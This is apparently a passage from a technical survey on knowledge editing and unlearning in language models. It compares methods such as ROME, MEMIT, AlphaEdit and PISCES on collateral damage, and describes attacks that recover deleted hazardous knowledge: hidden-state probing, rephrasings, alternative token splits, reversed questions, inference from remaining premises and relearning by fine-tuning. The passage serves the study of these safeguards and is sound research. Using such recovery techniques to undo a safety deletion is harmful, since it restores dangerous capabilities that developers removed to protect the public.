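| Concept | Features chosen | Features matching the concept (%) | Target accuracy | Similar domain | MMLU | Target accuracy after relearning |
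|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancient Rome | 4 | 50 | 2.7 | 76.7 | 100.0 | 40.5 |
| Golf | 9 | 100 | 3.8 | 85.3 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| Harry Potter | 5 | 100 | 4.5 | 78.5 | 97.3 | 31.8 |
| Guns | 17 | 100 | 8.0 | 64.5 | 84.9 | 52.0 |
| Gambling | 8 | 100 | 10.0 | 88.8 | 92.0 | 26.6 |
| Republic of Ireland | 6 | 100 | 10.7 | 88.6 | 98.9 | 67.8 |
| Baseball | 13 | 100 | 13.6 | 94.4 | 99.8 | 77.2 |
| Cannabis | 13 | 85 | 20.5 | 62.5 | 96.0 | 29.4 |
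| Culture of Greece | 8 | 100 | 27.2 | 88.3 | 101.2 | 68.1 |
| Uranium | 7 | 0 | 36.8 | 91.8 | 100.0 | 42.1 |
| Pornography | 5 | 0 | 40.0 | 95.6 | 99.8 | 53.3 |

The deletion worked worst for uranium and pornography, the two concepts with no matching features. The features chosen for uranium represented nuclear matters in general, with top tokens such as "nuclear", "radioactive" and "isotope". Across the eleven concepts, the correlation between matching features and remaining accuracy was −0.72. This correlation depends mainly on uranium and pornography, since Ancient Rome had the lowest accuracy even though only half its features matched. Uranium is the tested concept most closely related to weapons, so its poor result matters more than the average for anyone who wants to remove hazardous knowledge.

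Matching features did not guarantee a lasting deletion either. All the features for golf and gambling matched clearly, but after relearning, accuracy was 76.9% for golf and 26.6% for gambling. A good match is therefore a poor predictor of how much of the knowledge an attacker could recover.

A developer could try to make up for poor features by editing more value vectors, but every rebuilt vector contains an error. Let v be the original vector and v̂ the autoencoder's reconstruction of it before any edit. The difference e = v − v̂ is what the autoencoder failed to capture, and PISCES loses it when it replaces the vector. Whenever the neuron fires with activation a, the layer's output is missing a·e, even if the text has nothing to do with the concept. If many vectors are edited, the output is missing the sum of these terms. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that this could harm both coherence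 and unrelated knowledge, which is why PISCES has the threshold τ. A high threshold limits the errors but leaves more of the concept in the vectors below it.

They also found a correlation of −0.64 between the number of chosen features and the MMLU score, and suggest that accumulated errors are the likely cause. Most of this correlation comes from guns, which had the most features and the lowest score. Without guns, the correlation in their figures is only about −0.17. The errors are real, but this comparison is weak evidence of how quickly they add up. Part of the loss may also be avoidable, because a method could subtract only the concept's contribution from the original vector and keep e, as Suslik and colleagues do when editing token embeddings.

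Better autoencoders would help with both problems, but good ones are hard to find. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used these two models because researchers had already trained autoencoders for every feed-forward layer. Wu et al. found in *AxBench* that sparse autoencoders were not competitive with simpler methods at detecting concepts or steering a model's output.

PISCES may also favour the wrong layers because it chooses features by the words they promote. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that this method is less reliable in early layers, but Guo and colleagues had the most success editing early lookup layers. PISCES may therefore miss features that help to look up a fact and find mostly those that help to express it, which would fit its weaker results on multiple-choice questions.

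## Damage to knowledge that should stay

MEMIT and AlphaEdit damaged knowledge of related subjects when researchers used them to remove whole concepts. Editing can also damage knowledge that seems unrelated to the target. Tests detect more or less of this damage depending on which questions they include.

### Measuring the damage

Researchers use five main measures.

- Accuracy on random facts. The zsRE dataset pairs each edit with a question about an unrelated fact.
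- Accuracy on neighbouring facts. CounterFact pairs each edit with ten prompts about other subjects that share the relation and the original answer. The neighbourhood score is the percentage of prompts for which the model still gives the true answer a higher probability than the edit's false one.
- Accuracy on similar domains, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues used to test PISCES.
- General benchmarks, such as MMLU or GLUE, a set of language tasks that includes judging whether two sentences mean the same.
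- Fluency. The usual score measures how varied the two- and three-word sequences in generated text are, so it falls when a model repeats itself. *See the Unseen* (2024) objects that this is not fluency in the ordinary sense.

A test on random facts can easily miss damage to facts related to the edited one. Meng and colleagues used MEND, a method that trains a second network to compute weight changes, to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine in GPT-2 XL. The edited model also gave medicine as the physicist Robert Millikan's field. If a test of 1,000 random facts included three about physicists and the edit spoiled all three, the score would fall by only 0.3 percentage points.

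Similarly, when Meng and colleagues fine-tuned one layer on each new fact, accuracy on unrelated zsRE questions barely changed, from 24.2% to 23.2%, but the neighbourhood score on CounterFact fell from 78.1 to 40.4. With ROME, it fell only to 75.4. The unedited model could answer only about a quarter of the zsRE questions, so its accuracy on that test had little room to fall.

The neighbourhood score compares only two answers, so a model that has stopped working scores about 50 instead of zero. It also leaves out other facts about the edited subject, which ROME puts at particular risk because they share the subject's key. The score can't be used when a deletion writes no false answer to compare with the true one, so the tester has to count correct answers before and after the edit instead.

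Fluency scores can miss problems that readers notice. Text from models edited with ROME and with a constrained form of fine-tuning had almost the same fluency score, but 15 volunteers tended to find the ROME text less fluent.

### Collapse under many edits

In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J one fact at a time and tested the models as the edits accumulated. With ROME, the damage was gradual at first. Almost every new edit succeeded, but the neighbourhood score kept falling, some earlier edits were lost, and the model did worse on language tasks. Then, after somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits, a single edit erased nearly all the earlier ones and left the model unable to do any of the language tasks.

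These "disabling edits" ruined the model even when Gupta and colleagues made them first. On average, they moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as a normal edit did. With MEMIT, GPT-J lasted longer, collapsing after about 1,400 edits, and the edit that triggered the collapse was harmless when made first.

*Rebuilding ROME* (2024) reports that models edited with a new implementation of ROME kept their performance on other tasks over long sequences of edits. This suggests that the sudden collapse came largely from the original code rather than from rank-one editing itself. The gradual damage has been harder to prevent.

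The next table shows CounterFact scores for Llama-3-8B. Edit success is the percentage of edited prompts for which the new answer is more probable than the old one. The results for the unedited model and for 2,000 edits come from Fang and colleagues, and those for AlphaEdit after 5,000 and 10,000 edits come from Suresh and Hariharan. The other two rows come from *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, 2025), which introduces the ENCORE method.

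| Method | Edits | Edit success | Neighbourhood score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.9 | 89.5 |
| ROME | 2,000 | 64.4 | 49.4 |
| MEMIT | 2,000 | 65.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 2,000 | 98.9 | 67.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 5,000 | 49.0 | 49.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 10,000 | 69.4 | 52.9 |
| MEMIT | 10,000 | 49.7 | 51.3 |
| ENCORE | 10,000 | 88.8 | 60.1 |

AlphaEdit clearly delays the damage, but after 5,000 edits both of its scores are close to chance. Oddly, they partly recover by 10,000 edits. GPT-J recovered even more, and Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether the recovery was real or a fault in the evaluation.

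They also found that Llama-3-8B's MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 over the 10,000 edits. Its performance on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones that sound unsafe, was stable until about 5,000 edits and then declined sharply. Deleting thousands of dangerous facts this way could therefore make the model less likely to refuse other unsafe requests.

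The damage also varies between models. After 2,000 AlphaEdit edits, the neighbourhood score fell from 84.0 to 80.0 in Qwen2.5-3B but from 86.1 to 55.2 in Gemma-2-2B, where most of the edits also failed. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that Gemma-2's extra normalisation step after each feed-forward layer breaks the method's assumptions.

### Growing weights and newer methods

One explanation for the decline is that editing makes the norm of each edited matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) too large. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) found that these norms rose under all four editing methods it tested, while the norms of the other matrices stayed the same.

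In Llama-3-8B, Gupta and colleagues found that 10,000 edits doubled the norm with AlphaEdit and raised it more than tenfold with MEMIT. Larger outputs from a few layers can outweigh those from the rest. Layer 8's share of the combined norm of all the attention and feed-forward outputs rose from about 1% before editing to 7% after AlphaEdit and almost 40% after MEMIT. Gupta and colleagues call this "importance hacking", and it fits Hase and colleagues' suggestion that an edit can succeed by overriding other layers.

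ENCORE makes two changes to MEMIT. It stops the search for a new value once the wanted answer is the most probable, instead of continuing to raise its probability. It also penalises the size of the weight change, which adds one term, λₙI, to MEMIT's formula:

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ + λₙI)⁻¹

With both changes, the model kept its performance on MMLU and five language tasks through 10,000 edits. This supports the norm explanation but does not show that norm growth causes all the damage. AlphaEdit did great harm even though it only doubled the norm, and adding the penalty to it helped much less. ENCORE also caused a large loss of accuracy on nearby facts, which the benchmark results did not reflect. Its neighbourhood score was 60.1, compared with 89.5 for the unedited model.

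Newer methods last much longer. *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attributes the durability of two of them, UltraEdit and RLEdit, to a shared normalisation step. For each fact, these methods compute a gradient, which shows how the layer's output should change. They then subtract the average gradient over all the edits so far and divide by the standard deviation. Without this step, any change shared by the edits would build up. The paper's own method, StableEdit, also removes correlations between the gradient's entries and uses some initial edits to get reliable averages.

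Before editing, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 38.9% on unrelated questions. After 20,000 zsRE edits, it scored 1.4% with MEMIT, 26.3% with AlphaEdit and 48.2% with StableEdit. After 500,000 edits from another dataset, a model edited with StableEdit gave the new answer for 72.4% of the edited facts and scored 53.8% on unrelated questions, again higher than before editing.

An edit should not improve answers to unrelated questions. These answers most likely improved because the model learned the question format, which could hide the loss of some facts. Ma and colleagues did not use CounterFact's neighbouring prompts, so they may have missed damage to facts closely related to the targets. Their edits also wrote new answers rather than deleting facts, and half a million deletions might have different effects.

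### Predicting which facts will change

An edit should carry over to the consequences of the changed fact, but unwanted ripple effects change facts that should have stayed the same.

Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, try to predict these effects before making an edit. For each fact, they record the residual stream at the last token of the subject, just after the last of the layers that editing methods usually target. If hᵢ and hⱼ are the recorded vectors for two facts, their CLaRE score is the cosine of the angle between them:

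CLaRE(i, j) = (hᵢ · hⱼ) / (‖hᵢ‖ ‖hⱼ‖)

A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. The score probably works because each feed-forward layer computes its keys from the residual stream, so facts with similar vectors tend to have overlapping keys.

Baser and colleagues tested 1,000 pairs of facts in each of three models. They edited one fact in each pair and measured how much the log-probability of the other fact's answer changed. Across five editing methods, the rank correlation between this change and the CLaRE score was between 0.70 and 0.85. An earlier method that compares the two facts' gradients had correlations of 0.31 to 0.60 and needed nearly three times as much memory.

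Editing one fact had little effect on another when the pair scored below about 0.7, but the effect grew quickly above that score. In GPT-J, Kate Winslet's citizenship scored above 0.7 with 1,257 of the 11,427 facts in the collection. The high-scoring pairs formed clusters. In one cluster of 1,149 facts, 87.9% of these pairs joined facts about different subjects, so protecting only the other facts about an edited subject would leave most of the exposed facts unprotected.

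The correlations may overstate how well CLaRE would do on facts chosen at random. Baser and colleagues selected pairs of facts to cover a wide range of effects, but most pairs score between 0.2 and 0.6, where edits have little effect. Their results for Llama 3 are also inconsistent. The correlation with the change in the model's whole output is 0.80 to 0.88 in one table and 0.62 to 0.71 in another, although both tables are supposed to use the same pairs.

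A high score also does not guarantee a ripple effect. In GPT-2 XL, the capitals of Denmark and Sweden score 0.88, but editing the model to give London as Denmark's capital hardly affected its answer for Sweden. Baser and colleagues also describe some larger changes as minimal, including one of 2.12 in log-probability, which makes an answer about eight times more or less likely if the logarithm is natural.

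### Hazardous and ordinary knowledge

A developer could use CLaRE to find the harmless facts most at risk from deleting a hazardous one, then protect and test those facts. Baser and colleagues' collection consists of general facts about subjects such as people, countries and football clubs, so the 0.7 threshold might not hold for weapons-related knowledge.

Dangerous and harmless knowledge probably overlap a lot in subjects like biochemistry and computer security. Nerve agents and some Alzheimer's drugs act on the same enzyme, and a programmer fixing a security flaw has to know how an attacker could exploit it. If the model stores the dangerous and harmless facts separately, a more precise edit might remove only the dangerous ones. But what the enzyme does is a single fact with both medical and harmful uses, so deleting it also makes it unavailable to doctors.

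The tests for hazardous knowledge have the same problem. O'Brien and colleagues use the biology questions in WMDP as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, but describe the questions themselves as harmless. A deletion that really removes the knowledge these questions test must therefore remove some legitimate biology.

*RippleBench* (2025) measures how far the damage spreads by generating questions on topics at increasing distances from a hazardous one. All eight unlearning methods it tested on WMDP's biology questions reduced accuracy even on distant topics. However, accuracy fell much less on the topics closest to the WMDP questions than on the questions themselves. This is good if those topics are ordinary biology, but a serious gap in the unlearning if they contain the same dangerous knowledge in a different form. Edits to feed-forward layers might produce a different pattern.

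### What stronger edits cost

Editing one ordinary fact with ROME does little damage on average. In GPT-J, the neighbourhood score falls from 83.0 to 78.9, though this score does not measure damage to other facts about the same subject.

A developer can reduce the damage by weakening the edit, but the deletion may then be less complete. After 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-2 XL, stopping each search early, as ENCORE does, raised the neighbourhood score from 57.9 to 61.7. It also lowered success on rephrased prompts from 79.9 to 73.7, so the model more often gave the old answer a higher probability than the new one when the wording changed. In Llama-2-7B, however, early stopping improved both scores, probably because the stronger edits had damaged the model so badly that earlier edits were lost.

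Repeating an edit in several layers makes it stronger. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) tried this with ROME in GPT-J and stopped at six layers because the CounterFact scores had begun to show clear failures. More generally, *The Tokens Remember* (Baser, Nawal and colleagues, 2026) found that making edits harder to bypass caused wider changes to neighbouring knowledge. It also found that fine-tuning caused ripple effects 5.2 times as large as editing did.

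Removing a hazardous subject would probably do more damage than these figures show, because the developer would need many strong edits to closely related facts, and each edit could disturb the same harmless knowledge again.

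## Where a deleted fact can still be reached

Strong edits damage knowledge that should stay, so a developer has good reason to keep a deletion narrow. But a narrow edit may stop the model from revealing the fact in answer to one question while still allowing someone to recover it by asking another question or looking inside the model.

### Guesses from hidden states and rephrasings

Patil and colleagues measured how often this happens, using their rule that the attacker gets B guesses. For N deleted facts, the success rate of an attack is

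AttackSuccess@B = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[yᵢ ∈ Cᵢ]

where yᵢ is the true answer to question i and Cᵢ is the attacker's list of B candidates. The bracket counts as 1 if the answer is on the list and 0 if it isn't.

"Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?" tested 587 CounterFact facts and 454 zsRE facts that GPT-J knew, all with one-token answers. The main experiment used ROME to make the model reply "dummy" to each CounterFact question. The edits worked by the usual measures, and accuracy on random facts fell by less than one percentage point. But an attacker with 20 candidate answers taken from the model's hidden states (the residual stream at intermediate layers) recovered 38% of the deleted facts. Sampling 20 answers to automatic rephrasings of the question recovered 29%. Longer lists of candidates recovered few additional facts.

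Some of these successes may be luck. If the answer is a country, a list of 20 plausible countries could include it even if the model had never learned the fact. Luck is a less convincing explanation when the attacker has only one guess, and a single guess based on the hidden states was still right 18% of the time.

The next table gives the percentage of CounterFact facts that attacks recovered within 20 candidate answers after ROME edits with different goals. The hidden-state attack looks for tokens whose probability changes sharply between layers.

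| Goal of the edit | From hidden states | From rephrasings |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningless reply | 37.7 | 29.0 |
| Low probability for the true answer | 25.4 | 22.8 |
| True answer outside the top candidates at several layers | 20.3 | 27.8 |
| Even probabilities at several layers | 2.4 | 27.9 |
| Low probability for the true answer, on rephrasings too | 60.7 | 29.3 |

Making the probabilities even at several layers nearly stopped the hidden-state attack but had almost no effect on the rephrasing attack. Adding rephrasings to the edit blocked those exact wordings, but the attack still worked with even slightly different ones. A new wording probably gives the edited layer a slightly different key, so the edit makes only part of its intended change. Stronger edits reduced the leak but lowered accuracy on neighbouring facts by 27.8 percentage points.

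Defences also tended to be specific to one attack. A defence that kept the true answer out of the top candidates cut the success rate of the attack it was designed for to 4.4%, but the hidden-state attack in the table still recovered 20.3% of the facts.

### How a test scores the answer

Patil and colleagues looked for the old answer, whereas most editing tests check for the new one, often in a way that makes success easy. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) edited models to correct wrong answers the models had given to ordinary questions, then let them answer freely. With Llama-2-7b-chat, six editing methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% on the usual tests. ROME succeeded 58.5% of the time and MEMIT 55.2%, but GRACE, which stores edits in an added module, succeeded only 1.2% of the time.

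Much of the gap comes from teacher forcing, in which the tester supplies the correct answer's earlier tokens while the model predicts the next one. If the answer is "Horacio Coppola", the model gets credit for producing "Coppola" after being given "Horacio", even if it would have begun with a different name. The usual tests also cut off the reply at the length of the correct answer. Yang and colleagues changed these conditions one at a time for 3,000 questions on Llama-3-8B. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it.

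| Test condition | ROME (%) | MEMIT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt from the edit, with teacher forcing | 98.5 | 96.5 |
| Task instructions added to the prompt | 93.0 | 90.7 |
| Model continues from its own tokens | 85.1 | 78.6 |
| Another model judges the whole answer, with no credit for part of it | 78.3 | 70.4 |
| Reply runs to its natural end | 55.6 | 52.9 |

ROME's performance fell most when the model could finish its response. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated or contradicted it. One replied that April Fools' Day ends on "April 1st", but continued "ends at noon on April 2nd".

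These failures show how a test of deletion could go wrong. If a model says "I don't know" and then gives the deleted answer, a test that checks only the first few tokens will count the deletion as a success. The test of LAW, which covered ten tokens, might have missed some answers this way. The failures do not show that old facts survived, because the models had answered the questions wrongly before the edits.

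### Other forms of the question

A multiple-choice question can bring out knowledge that an open question misses, because it includes the answer and the model only has to recognise it. For example, when Guo and colleagues used causal tracing to guide their edits, the edits mostly worked on the training prompt but failed in the multiple-choice format.

Asking in another language may be just as effective at reaching a deleted fact, since Verma and colleagues found that Hindi and Urdu keys barely overlap with English ones. Low overlap predicts a leak but doesn't confirm it, so a developer would still have to ask the questions in each language.

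A reversed question avoids the edit for a different reason. When Niu and colleagues edited a model to give Rome as Canada's capital, they targeted the key for "Canada". The reversed prompt, "Ottawa is the capital of", starts from a different key, which would explain why the model still completed it with "Canada". A developer who wants to delete a link between two names therefore has to make an edit with each name as the subject.

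### The same words in different tokens

Even a prompt with the original wording can get past an edit if the words are split into different tokens. A model's vocabulary usually allows several ways of splitting a word, so "Ottawa" might be one token or several shorter ones. The standard tokeniser always splits the same text the same way, and developers edit and test with that split, but someone running an open-weight model can feed it any valid one.

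In *The Tokens Remember*, Baser and colleagues tested six editing and unlearning methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on five models with 8 to 13 billion parameters. They tried 30 random alternative splits of each prompt, and on average 38.6% of the splits brought back the old answer. They rate AlphaEdit as the most robust of the six methods, but when it was used on Llama 3, 47.3% of the splits of CounterFact prompts still brought back the old answer.

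Some splits fail even on an unedited model, so the figures need a baseline. On questions about real authors, 70.1% of the alternative splits got the right answer from Llama 3 before a MEMIT edit and 43.8% did afterwards. The edit therefore blocked fewer than four in ten of the splits that had worked before.

An attacker needs only one split to work, but has to recognise the old answer among the other replies. Baser and colleagues picked out likely answers without the original model, by choosing splits with suitable internal activations and counting which answers recurred. Their first choice was the old answer for 60.9% of the edited facts, and their top five included it for 74.5%. Patil and colleagues found a lower rate, but the models and methods differ too much for a direct comparison.

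A company that runs its own model can enforce the standard split, but with open weights the edit itself would have to block the other splits. Baser and colleagues repeatedly added the successful splits to a MEMIT edit. After four rounds, the share of splits that still succeeded fell from 32% to 4%, but the edit's effect on neighbouring facts grew 8.6-fold.

### Consequences of an edit

A model's answers may also reveal a deleted fact through what follows from it. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests whether an edit carries over to related facts. One of its edits gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The table uses this example to illustrate four of the benchmark's six types of test, and gives the average accuracy of three editing methods on GPT-2 XL.

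| Type | What the edited model should say | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Prince is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| Compositionality I | Nicholas's profession, when asked for the professions of Prince's siblings | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| Compositionality II | Nicholas, when asked for the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 |
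| Relation specificity | The same mother for Prince as before | 34.4 | 37.6 | 39.1 |

The remaining two types are subject aliasing, which replaces "Prince" with "Prince Roger Nelson" in the question, and preservation, which tests whether the model still names Prince's other siblings. Accuracy on aliases was at least 86.8% in every setting. Averaged over all six types, the editing methods scored between 38% and 66%, depending on the model and the set of facts. Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had succeeded on the original question, so the errors came from successful edits that failed to spread.

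Facts about well-known subjects were harder to change consistently. When ROME edited GPT-J, accuracy on logical generalisation was 53.8% for randomly chosen facts but 5.5% for facts about popular subjects, which have many more connections.

Later papers disagree about which type is hardest. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) names two-step questions, and notes that accuracy falls further with three or four steps. *ChainEdit* (2025) names logical generalisation. The answer seems to depend on the editing method, since MEND did worst on the two-step questions, while ROME and MEMIT did worst on logical generalisation.

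When Cohen and colleagues put the new fact in the prompt and left the weights unchanged, the models could often infer its consequences. This method beat ROME by 29 points on LLaMA, which suggests that the weakness is mainly in the edits rather than in the models' reasoning.

A low score on RippleEdits does not necessarily mean that a deletion has failed, because the benchmark requires the new answer, whereas a deletion only requires the old one to be gone. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures of ROME on each of three models and found that the old answer had survived in 20.5% to 27% of them. In the rest, the model gave no answer, a different wrong answer or unrelated text. Those failures did not reveal the old answer, but a user who needed the related facts would have lost them.

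### When the right consequences are unclear

RippleEdits tests consequences that follow from an edit by fixed rules, but many edits have no consequences that can be listed this way. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) describes twelve open problems, several of them inherited from the philosophy of belief revision, the study of how a rational person should change their mind. Suppose a reliable source says that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian or both from somewhere else, and philosophers have no agreed way to decide which possibility is closest to the real world. A tester therefore cannot say what probability the edited model should give to Obama being American.

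Hase and colleagues point out that an edit that negates a fact often doesn't specify what should replace it. For example, if the edit is that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, it doesn't specify where the model should place them instead.

Deletion avoids part of this problem because the model only has to lose the old fact, such as an address, and doesn't need a new one to replace it. In principle, deletion even has a definite standard, which is the model that retraining without the fact would produce. But nobody knows what that model would infer about related facts until someone trains it, and it might well infer the deleted fact.

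To get an exact standard, Hase and colleagues trained a small model with 83 million parameters on generated sentences in which some facts made others more likely. Where a person studied, for example, affected their probable occupation. They fitted a Bayesian model to the same data, which gave the correct probability of each job:

P(job) = Σ P(job | school) × P(school)

The sum runs over all the schools. If an edit changes the school, the probabilities of the jobs should change too. Hase and colleagues edited the small model by fine-tuning with a rank-one change to its feed-forward matrices. The edited model gave the requested answer every time. When the most likely related answer should also have changed, it gave the correct new one 1% of the time. They accept that a larger model might do better, and they tried only one editing method.

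Related facts left in the model could weaken a deletion. If a model no longer names someone's school but still gives an occupation typical of that school's graduates, the occupation is a clue to the school. Under Deeb and Roger's definition, even a weak clue means some information remains.

### Rebuilding a fact from its premises

Sometimes the remaining facts are enough to settle the answer. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give an example with an invented family. A developer deletes the fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross, but the model still knows two others:

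- Wyatt Ross's father is Xavier Ross.
- Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross.

The deleted fact follows by the rule

(X, husband, Z) and (Y, father, Z) → (X, child, Y)

with Camila as X, Wyatt as Y and Xavier as Z. In a real family the conclusion would only be likely, since Camila might be Wyatt's stepmother, but an attacker would still have learned a good deal. It doesn't matter whether the model makes the inference itself or the attacker asks for the two premises and makes it.

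To prevent this, the developer also has to delete either of the two premises. But that premise may itself follow from other facts. If the developer deletes the fact that Xavier is Wyatt's father, but the model still stores that Wyatt is Xavier's child, the premise can be deduced again, so the developer has to delete that second fact too.

Wu and colleagues formalise the requirement. Let K be everything the model knows, U the facts that the method removes and R the rules. The deductive closure Ω(K \ U, R) contains the remaining facts and everything that follows from them under the rules. A method "deeply unlearns" a fact if the fact is not in this closure. A removal set is minimal if leaving any part of it in place would make the fact deducible again. A fact often has several minimal sets. In their data of 400 family relationships and 48 rules, their search found between 6 and 17 for more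 than half the facts.

They score a method by its recall, the share it removes of the minimal set it comes closest to removing in full. By the definition of a minimal set, any recall below 100%, even 80%, leaves the fact deducible. The four methods they tested, all of which unlearn by training, either missed supporting facts or lost more than 20% of unrelated ones while deleting a single fact. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) also warns that someone can piece together a removed fact by asking indirect questions, so tests that treat facts separately overstate how much a model has forgotten.

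Nobody has a list of the premises from which a real model could infer a deleted fact. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) try to find them. They note that deletion requires tracing backward from the target fact to whatever supports it, whereas editing research traces forward from a changed fact to its consequences. Their method, DUMIC, queries the model about the subject, follows the connections in its replies and keeps the chains that support the target. It also extracts names from the model's intermediate layers that don't appear in the replies, which uncovered many more chains.

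DUMIC then selects which facts to remove. Suppose the target fact is that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, and the model holds these supporting facts with the confidence shown.

| Supporting fact | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Arthur is Ron's father | 0.90 |
| Arthur is Ginny's father | 0.70 |
| Molly is Ron's mother | 0.95 |
| Molly is Ginny's mother | 0.80 |

One chain runs through Arthur and another through Molly, and the deletion must break both. DUMIC picks the set of facts with the lowest total confidence, here the two facts about Ginny, at 0.70 + 0.80 = 1.50. Deleting them means the model no longer knows who Ginny's parents are. Low confidence is a questionable measure of a fact's value, because a model may be unsure of something users badly need.

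Wang and colleagues tested this on facts from the Harry Potter novels in two models of about 30 billion parameters. Deleting only the target left it easy to infer, and deleting every supporting fact severely damaged the models. The selected cuts produced much deeper forgetting than deleting the target alone and did less damage than deleting everything. But a cut covers only the chains that the search has found. The target must also fit into a single statement, such as who is whose sibling.

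### Dangerous ability from harmless knowledge

Hazardous knowledge is seldom a single fact. Barez and colleagues distinguish knowledge, such as a particular fact, from a capability, which comes from combining many pieces of knowledge, possibly from different fields. For example, a model might rebuild a security exploit from basic programming concepts even after a developer has removed every description of the exploit. None of these concepts is dangerous on its own, and a useful model has to know most of them.

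They also argue that deletion could make matters worse. If an edit removes one route to a harmful substance, the model might produce another that is harder to detect. Removing information about security flaws might also cause a model to miss them in code it is supposed to protect.

Barez and colleagues argue this from how capabilities work and do not measure how often models rebuild what they have lost. The strength of the argument depends on what the developer wants to delete. A model cannot deduce a private phone number, so the deletion can hold if the edit reaches every place that stores the number. A laboratory measurement that theory does not predict is similar. But if a procedure follows from textbook chemistry, a model that reasons well enough can work it out again, and preventing this would require deleting some of that chemistry too.

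A deletion that works in one model could also fail in a more capable one that can connect the remaining facts. A developer would therefore have to test not only whether the edited model has forgotten particular facts, but also whether it can still carry out the dangerous task when given time to reason and deliberate help from the tester. Barez and colleagues expect the list of things to delete to need repeated revision as testers find new ways for the capability to appear.

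## Whether deleted knowledge returns after fine-tuning

Someone who has downloaded an edited model can fine-tune it as well as prompt it. A little fine-tuning may bring back deleted facts that no prompt recovers. This could also happen by accident when a user trains the model for an unrelated task.

### Training on some facts and asking about others

Deeb and Roger's relearning test trains an unlearned model on some of the deleted facts, then checks whether it can recall others that it could not infer from them. The test can expose facts that an unlearning method has only hidden. If the method gave the model a general tendency to get such questions wrong, training on some of the answers should reverse that tendency and bring back the others.

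They ran the test on Llama 3 8B with four sets of multiple-choice questions.

- Years asks when major events of the 20th century happened.
- MMLU questions come from broad categories that share little information.
- WMDP-Deduped keeps 785 of the 3,260 WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity, leaving out those that test skills or resemble one another.
- Random Birthdays pairs invented names with random years of birth. The model could not have known these, so Deeb and Roger first taught them to it by fine-tuning.

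They tried RMU and two other unlearning methods. Gradient difference raises the model's error on the forget set while keeping it low on the retain set, and the other method trains the model on wrong answers. All three used plain sentences, whereas the attack and the final test used multiple-choice questions, so a method could not pass by spoiling a single format. The main results cover only models that lost at most 5% of their accuracy on retained knowledge. The measure is

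recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after the attack) / (accuracy of the original model after the same training)

with both accuracies taken on the held-out questions. For the three datasets of facts that Llama had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Some of this is guesswork, since the ratio does not subtract the 25% that a guesser would score. If the original model scored 70%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 61.6%, which is 81% of the original's lead over guessing. Most of the knowledge had still survived.

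Even when Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on retained knowledge fell to 25%, the attack recovered much of the knowledge in the Years dataset.

Random Birthdays was the exception. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods stayed below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% accuracy after the same training, so these two methods may have erased nearly everything. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge from fine-tuning is superficial and easy to reverse. If so, the many experiments that teach a model invented facts and then delete them will make deletion look easier than it is.

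### Whether the attack teaches the answers

Fine-tuning might supply the knowledge it appears to recover. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed that this can happen in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model that predates the TOFU dataset of facts about fictitious authors, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions from that dataset. Its accuracy on held-out questions rose significantly, although it could not have known any of the facts beforehand. They say the held-out questions concerned different people, but there are ten questions for each fictitious author, so whether this is true depends on how they split the data. The model could also have learned patterns in how the questions were written.

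The best control is to run the same attack on a model that never had the knowledge, which is how Deeb and Roger got the 31.2% figure for birthdays. No version of Llama lacks the facts in the other three datasets, but for biology, the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues released could serve as the control.

Accuracy can also recover after fine-tuning on so few examples that they are unlikely to have taught the model the answers. Feng and colleagues cite a result by Łucki and colleagues in which RMU reduced a model's accuracy on the biology part of WMDP from 64.4% to 29.9%. Fine-tuning on just five examples from the retain set raised it to 62.4%. This part of WMDP has more than a thousand questions, so five examples could hardly have contained the answers.

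Researchers disagree about which training text best restores deleted knowledge. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) requires only that the text give no direct information about the test questions. In *BLUR* (2025), even barely related text raised scores, and closely related text raised them further. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) instead attributes recovery mainly to similar syntax. Feng and colleagues found that recovery usually took fewer examples when the attack used the same format as the unlearning, so an attacker who knows that format has an advantage.

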